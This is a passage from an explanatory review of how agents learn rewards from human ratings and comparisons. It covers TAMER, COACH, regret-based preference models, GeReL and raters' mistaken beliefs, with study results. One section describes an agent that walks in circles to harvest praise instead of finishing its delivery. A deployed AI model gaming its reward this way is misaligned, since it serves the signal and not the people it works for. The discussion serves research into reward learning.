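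With a machine rater, two rating categories worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which either happens or doesn't, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half done. Four were worse in both tasks. On a real robot, agents trained on Gemini's ratings opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for agents rewarded only for finishing. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that such agents could inherit the biases of the model that rates them.

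### The case for comparisons

Raters don't need a scale to compare two runs. If Ann's severity lowers her ratings of both runs by the same amount, it doesn't affect which one she prefers. Gradual drift in her standards over a month doesn't affect her preference either, because she judges both runs at the same time.

Comparisons can even reveal distances, if people make more mistakes when two runs are close. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) describes the usual model, which applies the rule for a noisily rational person to the choice between two runs. With β = 1, the owner would choose the dry path over the muddy one 95% of the time, as before, but over the mixed one only 88% of the time. Enough comparisons would therefore show that the muddy path is worse than the mixed one, even if she never compared them directly. This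 assumes that her mistakes follow the formula.

Evidence also suggests that people find comparisons easier. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave various tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Comparisons were typically faster and less noisy than scores, but each one provided less information. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough.

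Whether scores or comparisons give more accurate estimates depends on which has less error per answer, after allowing for the lower information in a comparison. Suppose raters spread n scores equally over d runs, and the squared error of a single score averages σ². Each run receives n/d scores, so the squared error of its mean is σ²d/n, and the total for all d runs is σ²d²/n. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the total squared error from n comparisons is also proportional to d²/n, provided that the designer chooses the pairs well. Doubling the data halves the error in either case, so collecting more data favours neither format.

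The choice of which pairs of runs to compare makes a large difference. Comparing every run with every other run works well, and so does comparing each run with one standard recording. Comparing runs in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, is much worse, because the error then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of runs.

### The case for ratings

A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit of information, while a rating can provide up to 1.6 bits with three categories and 3 bits with eight. Ratings provide less when raters use the categories unevenly. If a rater calls 90% of clips bad and 10% good, each rating provides less than half a bit on average.

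Each rating also places a run in relation to many others. If a person sorts 100 runs into three categories of nearly equal size, her ratings imply an order for 3,333 of the 4,950 possible pairs. She would need far more than 100 direct comparisons to order the same pairs. But the pairs aren't independent evidence, and putting one run in the wrong category makes dozens of them unreliable.

White and colleagues warn that people comparing two runs can't report that both are bad, so a program that learns from comparisons may settle for the best of a poor set, with no sign of how far the agent still is from what the person wants. They have a fair point about what people can express, but neither their method nor R4 makes full use of it. Their method rescales the returns so that the best clip always scores 1, however poor it is, and R4 uses only ranks. If a rater renamed bad, neutral and good as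 good, very good and excellent, both programs would learn the same rewards. When she calls two runs bad, the programs learn only that both belong below the runs in her higher categories. A developer who reads the labels can also see whether the best run is good enough.

Muslimani and Taylor found a way to give some of this missing information to programs that learn from comparisons. Before asking for any feedback, they gave the program 50,000 steps of random behaviour, each labelled with the lowest possible reward. With simulated comparisons, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 tests and significantly worsened it in none. The method relies on random behaviour being close to the worst possible, as it usually is when a robot has to walk.

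### Which is faster?

White and colleagues tested the two formats on 20 non-experts. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds and showed one of three simulated robots. On average, people gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute.

This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, but the participants had only two rating categories, good and bad. Choosing between them probably takes less thought than picking a number on a finer scale. A rating with two categories also provides at most one bit, so ratings lose their advantage in information. And although people who rated gave more answers in the same time, people who compared judged more clips, about 17 a minute, because each comparison involves two.

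The effect on the agents was mixed. With a simulated cheetah, agents trained on ratings and on comparisons did about equally well overall, although one person's ratings produced a very poor agent. White and colleagues report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three participants with the best results, but selecting the best participants afterwards isn't a fair test of the format. In a third task, a backflip, the researchers judged videos of the results themselves and preferred the flip learned from ratings. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, but liked the two equally.

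Researchers can also combine ratings and comparisons. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first to separate good behaviour from bad, then comparisons to distinguish between runs in the same category. Kharyal and colleagues mention another compromise from earlier research, in which people say how strongly they prefer one run to the other. These graded comparisons outperformed plain ones, but people may use a preference scale as unevenly as any other.

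### Who did the rating

Much of this evidence comes from simulated raters or from the researchers themselves. Rose and colleagues used only simulated ratings, as did Wu and colleagues. White and colleagues used human ratings to compare different numbers of categories and found that three to seven worked better than two or eight, but the only rater was one of the researchers. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of algorithms that learn from comparisons, covering those proposed between 2012 and 2024. It found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms on people other than the authors.

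A simulated rater usually follows the rule that the algorithm assumes, so it can't show what happens when people don't. Muslimani and Taylor point to earlier work in which comparisons between algorithms gave different results with human feedback than with simulated feedback, so they tested their own method with 16 people.

Better testing would show which format people use more accurately, but neither format can remove an error that all the raters share. Severity cancels out of a comparison, but tedium doesn't, because it counts against only the longer run. If Ann and Ben are bored enough to rate the dry path below the muddy one, they will also choose the muddy one in a direct comparison, which is the same choice two people who don't mind mud would make.

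## The view that people rate the learner and its decisions

A dog owner who praises her puppy for sitting on command is telling him that he did the right thing, not how much the sitting was worth to her. In a year, she will simply expect him to sit. People may respond to robots in the same way. If so, their ratings would be a teacher's response to a learner, or a judgement of a decision, and a program that treated them as amounts of reward would misinterpret them even if the raters made no mistakes.

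### Praise as a label for an action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a training method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict how much approval she would give each action in each state. After every action it

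1. collects any feedback she has given since the previous action
2. compares the feedback with its prediction and corrects the prediction, or skips this step if she gave none, since she may have looked away
3. predicts her feedback for each action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction

The program doesn't look further ahead than that. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has to, because a move that earns less reward now may lead to more later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers those later effects when rating a move. When the owner of the delivery robot praises it for turning onto the dry path, she is thinking of the clean run to the door, so adding the praise she will give for the later steps would count the same benefit twice.

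In a test with Tetris, nine people used feedback to train agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. Three other programs had learned almost nothing after 100 games, but the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained agents ever did.

### Going round in circles for praise

Suppose the owner gives the robot 1 point for each step towards the door and takes off half a point for each step back. A TAMER agent predicts 1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it walks to the door. An agent that maximises its total points does better by stepping back and forth, because each round trip earns half a point and the robot can keep repeating it, but it earns nothing more after delivering the parcel. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, a robot one step from the door gets a discounted total of 2.1 points from stepping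 back and forth and only 1 from delivering.

The owner could remove the net gain by deducting a full point for each step back. Gains and losses would then cancel around any loop, as they do in potential-based shaping, but people don't seem to give feedback this way.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each trial showed one step by a different dog. Participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The experimenters added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that followed the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that tried only to maximise its total reward would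 have kept walking in circles.

The participants thought that dogs care about future praise. 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate which actions are correct and expect the learner to understand it that way.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's movements were fixed in advance, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total was still positive for 24 people, but the average had fallen to +0.67. Praise for correct steps also declined as the dog improved, perhaps because some people were weaning it off rewards.

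These dogs never learned from the feedback, so participants had no chance to see a dog exploit it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people taught real learning programs, some of which maximised praise while others treated it as a signal. People again showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. Punishment seems to work similarly. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one, as long as it communicated disapproval.

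But people don't all communicate the same thing. In the 2015 experiment with single steps, 17 people praised correct actions and punished incorrect ones, but another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of the second group had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had probably understood it. A TAMER agent trained by someone in that group would predict praise in both directions along the path and might never reach the house.

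### More praise than punishment

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how untrained people teach a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal. These teachers gave more praise than punishment, possibly to motivate the robot.

A teacher who is equally lenient towards every whole run doesn't change how the runs rank, but one who adds 2 points to every step rewards delay. Each dry square should give the delivery robot a reward of -1. With 2 points of encouragement per move, it gives +1 instead, so a robot that adds up its rewards has a reason to keep walking around the depot. A TAMER agent doesn't have this problem if every action gets the same encouragement, because the order of its predictions stays the same.

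Teachers also rewarded actions that the robot had not yet taken. If the owner sees the robot turn to face the dry path and praises it to urge it on, a program that treats all praise as feedback will credit whatever the robot did last. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that people could guide its next action as well as judge its last one. They tested this change in a second study with human teachers and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. When teachers had a separate button for motivating the learner, they used the reward signal less for that purpose.

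### The same action gets a different rating

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each participant watched three attempts and gave feedback from −50 to 50 after every step. The dog's behaviour in the first two attempts differed between groups, but in the third, every group saw it avoid the green squares but take a detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third attempt.

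| The dog's first two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: avoided them but took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had previously done worse and punish the same step otherwise. Fatigue would not explain this difference between groups, since everyone had watched the same number of attempts, although it could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on.

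This also differs from the contrast effect in ratings of Atari agents, where a run by one agent changed people's ratings of another. That effect is hard to defend if the ratings are supposed to measure quality. But a teacher has good reason to judge a learner by its own past, because her feedback then shows it which way to change.

### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles an action's *advantage*:

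A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the policy's average in that state. The formula for noisily rational choice uses a different version of advantage, which compares an action with the best one available.

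Suppose the robot can leave the depot by three routes, worth 4, 6 and 8 points to its owner. Her feedback on the middle route depends on which route the robot usually takes.

| What the robot usually does | Average value | Feedback on the route worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the route worth 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Takes the routes worth 4 and 6 equally often | 5 | +1 |
| Always takes the route worth 6 | 6 | 0 |
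| Always takes the route worth 8 | 8 | −2 |

The route's value to her stays at 6, but a program that treats her feedback as reward would estimate that this value had gradually fallen.

Advantage explains why praise fades once a learner has mastered something, and why a partly correct action can earn praise early on and criticism later. But it doesn't fit all of MacGlashan and colleagues' results. A dog that took the detour in all three attempts was doing what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, yet people rated it −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing it with the route they wanted, or losing patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback. An average of the learner's past behaviour and the teacher's target might describe people's standard better than either alone, but the experiment did not test this.

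### Learning from advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses feedback to adjust the agent's policy directly. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, each piece of feedback f changes them by

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that common actions collect more feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve.

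TAMER can go wrong when trainers give less praise over time, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first praised it many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once, it moved forward. TAMER had predicted a large amount of praise for staying, so a single unit of praise lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

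COACH also learned five behaviours on this robot, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer had to build up in stages. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to give the feedback that COACH is designed for.

COACH produces a policy but no reward function, so it gives a robot little guidance when the map changes. Advantage also contains less information about rewards than a return does, because an action worth 6 against an average of 5 gets the same praise as one worth 106 against an average of 105. Inferring value from feedback requires knowing what the rater thought the agent's usual behaviour was at the time, and the rater can only estimate that behaviour by watching the agent.

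### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

A comparison avoids part of this problem, because both runs face the same standard. But the rater might still be comparing the robot's decisions and not the rewards it collected. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with the lower *regret*, which is the total shortfall of the robot's decisions from the best ones available:

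regret = sum over steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the expected return from following the best policy from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy. Each step's regret is therefore the negative of the advantage under the best policy, rather than under the robot's own policy.

Suppose a robot starts four squares from the door in each of two clips and loses 1 point per move. In the first clip it makes two moves towards the door, and in the second it makes two moves away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. But the second robot now needs six more moves, for a total of eight when four would have been enough, so its regret is 4, while the first robot's is 0. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues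 give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. Until it hits the wall, it has a higher return than a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped.

The two models give the same ranking of complete runs from the same start when every move succeeds, because each run's regret is then the gap between its return and the best possible return. The muddy run's return of 2 is 3 below the best possible, for example, so its regret is 3. The rankings can differ when clips stop before the outcome. This complicates the case for short clips, which make it easier for people to add up the moments but leave out most of what a decision leads to.

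The models also differ in how luck affects a person's judgement. A person who judges by return prefers buying a lottery ticket that wins to buying none, while one who judges by regret thinks buying a ticket is a mistake whether or not it wins.

### What each kind of comparison can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length are enough to find a reward function with the right optimal policies. This is because a clip has zero regret only if every decision in it is optimal, and no clip can have less. The clips that beat or tie with all others therefore show which actions are optimal in every state.

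Comparisons based on return don't always reveal which decision is better. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the robot should play safe. A person who always prefers the higher return would give the same answers in both cases, ranking a win above safety and safety above a loss. The robot could infer the size of the prize only from how often she made mistakes, if she made any.

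Lapses don't help with the second problem. In tasks that can end early, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, as it did for the delivery robot, but it doesn't affect comparisons between clips of the same length. The third problem is that one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor.

The theorem for regret guarantees the right optimal policies only for the task in which people made the comparisons. Two reward functions that give the same optimal policies there may give different ones if the task changes, for example because of roadworks. The theorem also assumes that people can recognise the best decision.

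### Evidence from people

To find out how people compare clips, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for moving, hitting roadblocks or running into sheep. The participants therefore knew the reward function, and Knox and colleagues could calculate the return and regret of every clip. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

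The regret model predicted people's answers better than the return model, though neither predicted individual answers well. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to giving people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. For a given difference in return between two clips, people tended to prefer the one that left the van in a better position, which is direct evidence that they weren't judging by return alone.

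When the program had few comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the other model. With many comparisons, the rewards from both models always produced near-optimal driving.

These findings might also apply to ratings. An owner who sees the robot make two moves away from the door could give the clip a low score for going the wrong way, even though those moves reduce the reward very little. But Knox and colleagues tested comparisons, and people may answer differently when they judge a clip on its own.

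### Changing the raters to fit the model

Programmers usually respond to results like these by changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Using the van game, they tested three approaches, each with one version that favoured return and another that favoured regret:

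- displaying each clip's return or regret next to it
- teaching people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose
- replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making

They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards.

| Approach | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned rewards |
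|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Return | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, same game | Return | Yes | Worse |
| Teaching, same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, new game | Return | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, new game | Regret | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Return | Slightly | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

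Displaying the quantity works only if the researchers already know the reward function, and then they don't need to learn it. Teaching is more practical, and it had strong effects in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that teaching regret failed to carry over to the new game because calculating it tired people out. There may also have been less room for improvement, because in the new game people with no special teaching fitted the regret model better than people taught to use return fitted the return model.

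The last column needs caution because the experimenters judged it from graphs and, apart from the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. Teaching regret apparently improved the rewards learned in the new game even though it had not moved people's answers towards regret, which suggests that some of these improvements could be due to chance. The poor result for teaching return shows that answers can fit a model closely and still be bad for learning rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this result to the return model's failure to identify the reward.

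Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to random places, the experimenters asked another group which path they would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, the question significantly increased agreement with the regret model, which ignores luck.

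### Correcting a bias or imposing an assumption?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change only how people express what they want. This is a reasonable description of their experiments. They had told participants what everything in the game was worth, so they could check whether the learned rewards led to good driving by that standard. Explaining a vague question to someone who knows that a crash costs $50 doesn't change her values, even if she had answered it in an unexpected way.

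There are good reasons to explain the question to raters outside the laboratory too. "Which do you prefer?" could refer to the outcome, the decision or the robot's progress, and raters who have to guess will guess differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a learning system would be trained on those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A program can't interpret such an answer correctly without information about which question the person was answering.

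But when nobody knows the reward function in advance, a better fit no longer shows that the raters are expressing their values more accurately. An owner with good reasons to care how a run ends can learn to add up the steps and ignore the ending. Her answers will then fit the return model, and the robot will learn to ignore the ending too, even though it matters to her. The better fit would also remove the only sign of this problem, which was the disagreement between her answers and the model.

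Whether the teaching corrects a bias therefore depends on what the rater would say about the result. If she watches a robot trained on her new answers and prefers it to one trained on her old answers, the teaching has probably helped her express what she wants. This check should use complete runs in new surroundings, and the question should not repeat the wording of the lesson. The van experiments did not need this check because the rewards were known, but a developer who trains raters for a real task does need it.

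Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking raters separate questions about outcomes and decisions. Answers about outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers about decisions can show that buying a ticket is a bad idea. A rater can judge an outcome just by seeing what happened, but to judge a decision she also has to know what else the robot could have done and what information it had when it chose.

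## Raters who misjudge what the agent can do or did

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner grips carpet and tiles well but slips on hardwood floors and often gets stuck there. Its owner, who doesn't know this, watches it clean the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and gives it a low rating for missing a room. She was attentive and honest, but the robot was right to stay out. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, use this example and also describe the opposite mistake. An owner who thinks the robot cleans only one room at a time might give a high rating to a robot that is stuck in the living room and cleaning it very slowly.

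The harm done by the low rating depends on what the owner was rating. If she was rating the outcome, her rating is accurate, because a dirty living room makes the run worth less to her. A program can learn from it that she dislikes dirty floors, combine this with the robot's true dynamics and still keep the robot off the hardwood. But if she was rating the robot's decision, she meant that it should have gone in. A program that assumes she knows about the slipping will conclude that she wants the living room cleaned even at the risk of the robot getting stuck.

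Burchfiel and colleagues claim that a program can learn from scores without knowing the demonstrator's dynamics. This holds only when the scores rate outcomes, because a rating of a decision depends on the dynamics the rater assumes, which may differ from the robot's.

### Rating a robot against an imagined one

Gong and Zhang's method is called GeReL, short for Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics. It assumes that the rater has a belief about what each of the robot's actions does. She imagines a robot for which this belief is true and which serves her preferences as well as it can, apart from occasional lapses. She then rates the real robot by how closely it matches the imagined one:

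rating = top rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the imagined robot would have taken the real robot's first action, p₂ is the same for the second action, and n is the number of steps. The part after the top rating is the *geometric mean* of the probabilities.

Suppose the imagined robot would take each of the vacuum cleaner's first two actions with probability 0.9, but would take the third, turning away from the living room, with a probability of only 0.1. The product is 0.081 and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.43, so the rating on a five-point scale is about 2.2. An ordinary average of the three probabilities would give 3.2. A single surprising action lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, but the length of the run doesn't by itself affect the rating, so a run that repeated the same three probabilities would also get 2.2.

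When two actions are equally good, the imagined robot takes each at most half the time, so the formula can't give a run made up entirely of such choices more than 2.5, even if every choice was perfect. A real rater would presumably give it a 5.

### Inferring the reward and the belief together

A low rating for skipping the living room has at least two explanations. The owner may think the robot can handle hardwood, or she may know about the risk and want the room cleaned anyway. To tell these apart, a program needs ratings of other decisions that depend on her belief about hardwood.

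Suppose the owner loses 8 points if the robot gets stuck, and the program is given this number. In one run, the robot skips the dirty living room. In another, the living room is already clean and the robot cuts across it, which saves time worth 1 point if it doesn't get stuck. The table shows the results of applying the exponential choice rule with β = 1 to two possible owners.

| Owner | Value of a clean living room | Believed chance of getting stuck | Rating for skipping the room | Rating for the short cut |
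|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the risk | 2 | 0% | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Aware, but very keen on a clean room | 12 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Both owners think entering the dirty room is worth 2 points on average, so they give the same low rating for skipping it. They rate the short cut differently, because it looks sensible only to someone who thinks the robot won't get stuck.

GeReL looks for such patterns across all the ratings at once. It starts with a range of plausible reward functions and a range of plausible beliefs, and then repeats four steps:

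1. It draws a sample of reward functions and beliefs from these ranges.
2. For each pair, it calculates how the imagined robot would behave.
3. It predicts the rating that the person would give to each run.
4. It shifts both ranges towards the pairs that predicted her real ratings best, while taking into account how plausible they were to begin with.

In a grid of 49 squares with four possible actions, inferring the person's belief means inferring 196 probability distributions, one for each action in each square. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and that having to infer the belief makes this problem worse. GeReL narrows the choice through its starting ranges and fixed rating formula. It needs some assumptions of this kind because ratings alone can't separate a person's values from her errors.

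### A person who confuses up and down

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a simulated 7-by-7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The robot produced random runs. The simulated person knew where she wanted it to go but thought the "up" action moved it down and "down" moved it up. In a second test, she was wrong about all four directions.

The researchers compared GeReL with three other methods. The first was GeReL with the person's belief fixed at the robot's true dynamics, which assumes that the person is right. The second was an existing method for inferring rewards and dynamics together, which they adapted to ratings. The third was IRL, which learned from how the mistaken person would steer the robot herself. The table gives the distance between the learned and the true rewards, where 0 is a perfect match.

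| Method | Error with up and down reversed | Error with all directions confused |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Adapted existing method | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL with beliefs assumed correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| IRL | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The last two methods learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted. If the reward is above the robot and the robot chooses "up", she gives it a low rating because she expects it to move down. A program that assumes she understands the controls infers that she wants the robot to go down. IRL has the same problem because she chooses "down" to make the robot go up when she steers it herself. Switching from ratings to demonstrations therefore doesn't help if the same false belief affects both.

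GeReL learned the right overall pattern, but its error was still nearly half that of the version that assumed correct beliefs. The test also suited GeReL, because the simulated ratings combined the person's true reward and false belief with random error, as GeReL assumes real ratings do. The simulated person also never learned from what she saw, whereas a real person would soon notice that the robot goes up when it chooses "up". False beliefs are more likely to survive when they concern something that rarely happens on screen, like getting stuck on hardwood.

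### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang then tested GeReL with people, using a scenario in which a robot buys a cup of coffee and delivers it to somebody's office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee while holding the umbrella. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot without a human shape. Both robots performed the same seven runs. The researchers designed the scenario so that the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee.

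They recruited 20 people for each robot through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They then removed anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed to give the lowest rating to a run of random actions, which left 12 people in each group. Before seeing any runs, the participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
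| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely than the mobile robot to spill the coffee, but it was actually less likely. They also said they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. GeReL inferred both differences between the groups from the ratings alone. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct wrongly inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

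The reversal probably occurs because a person who wants the robot to use an umbrella despite a high risk of spilling must care a lot about keeping it dry. The humanoid group thought the risk was high, but a program that assumes they knew the true, lower risk can explain the same ratings with a weaker preference.

This is encouraging, but the study is small. With two questions tested, a standard correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither difference would be significant. GeReL only had to predict the direction of two differences, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The study measured what people really wanted with a single survey question, and people may not know how much they care about a wet robot until they see one. Asking about spills and rain just before the ratings might also have made participants pay more attention to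 both, bringing their ratings closer to their answers.

Gong and Zhang suggest two uses for an inferred belief. The simpler is to tell the person that she is mistaken and hope this corrects her ratings. The other is to have the robot behave as she expects when feasible, so that its behaviour makes sense to her. This would work poorly for the vacuum cleaner, because it would have to drive onto the hardwood.

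### Misjudging how well the agent will behave

A rater can understand exactly what each action does and still be wrong about which actions the agent will choose. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater assumes perfect driving and prefers the clip of the short road, a car that imitates that clip imperfectly may go over the edge.

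The regret model of Knox and colleagues measures every action against the optimal policy. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the one the rater expects the agent to follow. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a second choice in which the right move wins a point and the wrong move loses one. To a rater who expects perfect play, the risky action is worth 1 point. But if the agent will make the wrong move 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2 points on average, so the safe one is better.

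Dandekar and colleagues argue that a rater should judge by the highest standard if she can give unlimited comparisons without error and the agent can learn any policy. When data are limited or the agent is clumsy, they argue that the ideal belief about what the agent can do is the one that leads to the best policy it can reach after training.

They also prove that if a false belief leads a rater to misjudge the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent's expected return is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the best it could have reached. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error of 2 points, the limit is 20 points. The agent can lose that much only if it is in the affected state at every step. If it spends 5% of its discounted time there, the limit drops to 1 point. The proof assumes clips of a single step, comparisons without random error and an agent that learns separately about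 each state.

To test the idea, they simulated an agent in a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated rater assumed a value for that share, which could be wrong. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Share of random moves that the rater assumed | Really 0% | Really 10% | Really 30% | Really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
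| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But wrongly assuming a perfect agent made the result worse by only 0.37 points with 30% random moves, where the confidence intervals overlap, and by 1.09 points with 50%. Assuming that a perfect agent was clumsy made it worse by between 4 and 6 points. In this grid, at least, a rater who doesn't know how good the agent is would do better to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

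### Changing what raters expect

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's expectations affect their answers. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in one video of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car instead of staying behind it. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

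The analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would favour caution more than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

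The researchers recruited 259 people but dropped more than 40% of them, mostly for failing attention checks. From the rest, they used only answers given with extremely high confidence, arguing that low confidence on platforms like the one they used often reflects a lack of engagement. That may be true, but a person might also have low confidence because they aren't sure what the car can do, and the study was about such people.

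To show that the videos had changed beliefs about this particular car, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills it should learn and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, score the answers for safety concerns. The scores were lower after the crash video. But a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, and a question about the car's skills can't fully rule this out.

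They advise developers to tell raters about the agent's known limitations, or to show them its current behaviour between rounds of rating. The examples should be representative, because a developer who hid the failures could steer raters towards the answers he wanted. The study didn't test whether agents perform better when trained on answers from better-informed raters.

Informing raters has a drawback if the reward function is meant to be reused with later agents. A rater who marks down the cliff road because the car is clumsy combines her dislike of crashes with a judgement about this year's car. If the program treats her ratings as pure preference, next year's better car will also avoid the cliff road. GeReL tries to model the rater's belief about the car separately from her preferences, so that the developer can later replace the belief with the truth.

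### Raters who see only part of what happened

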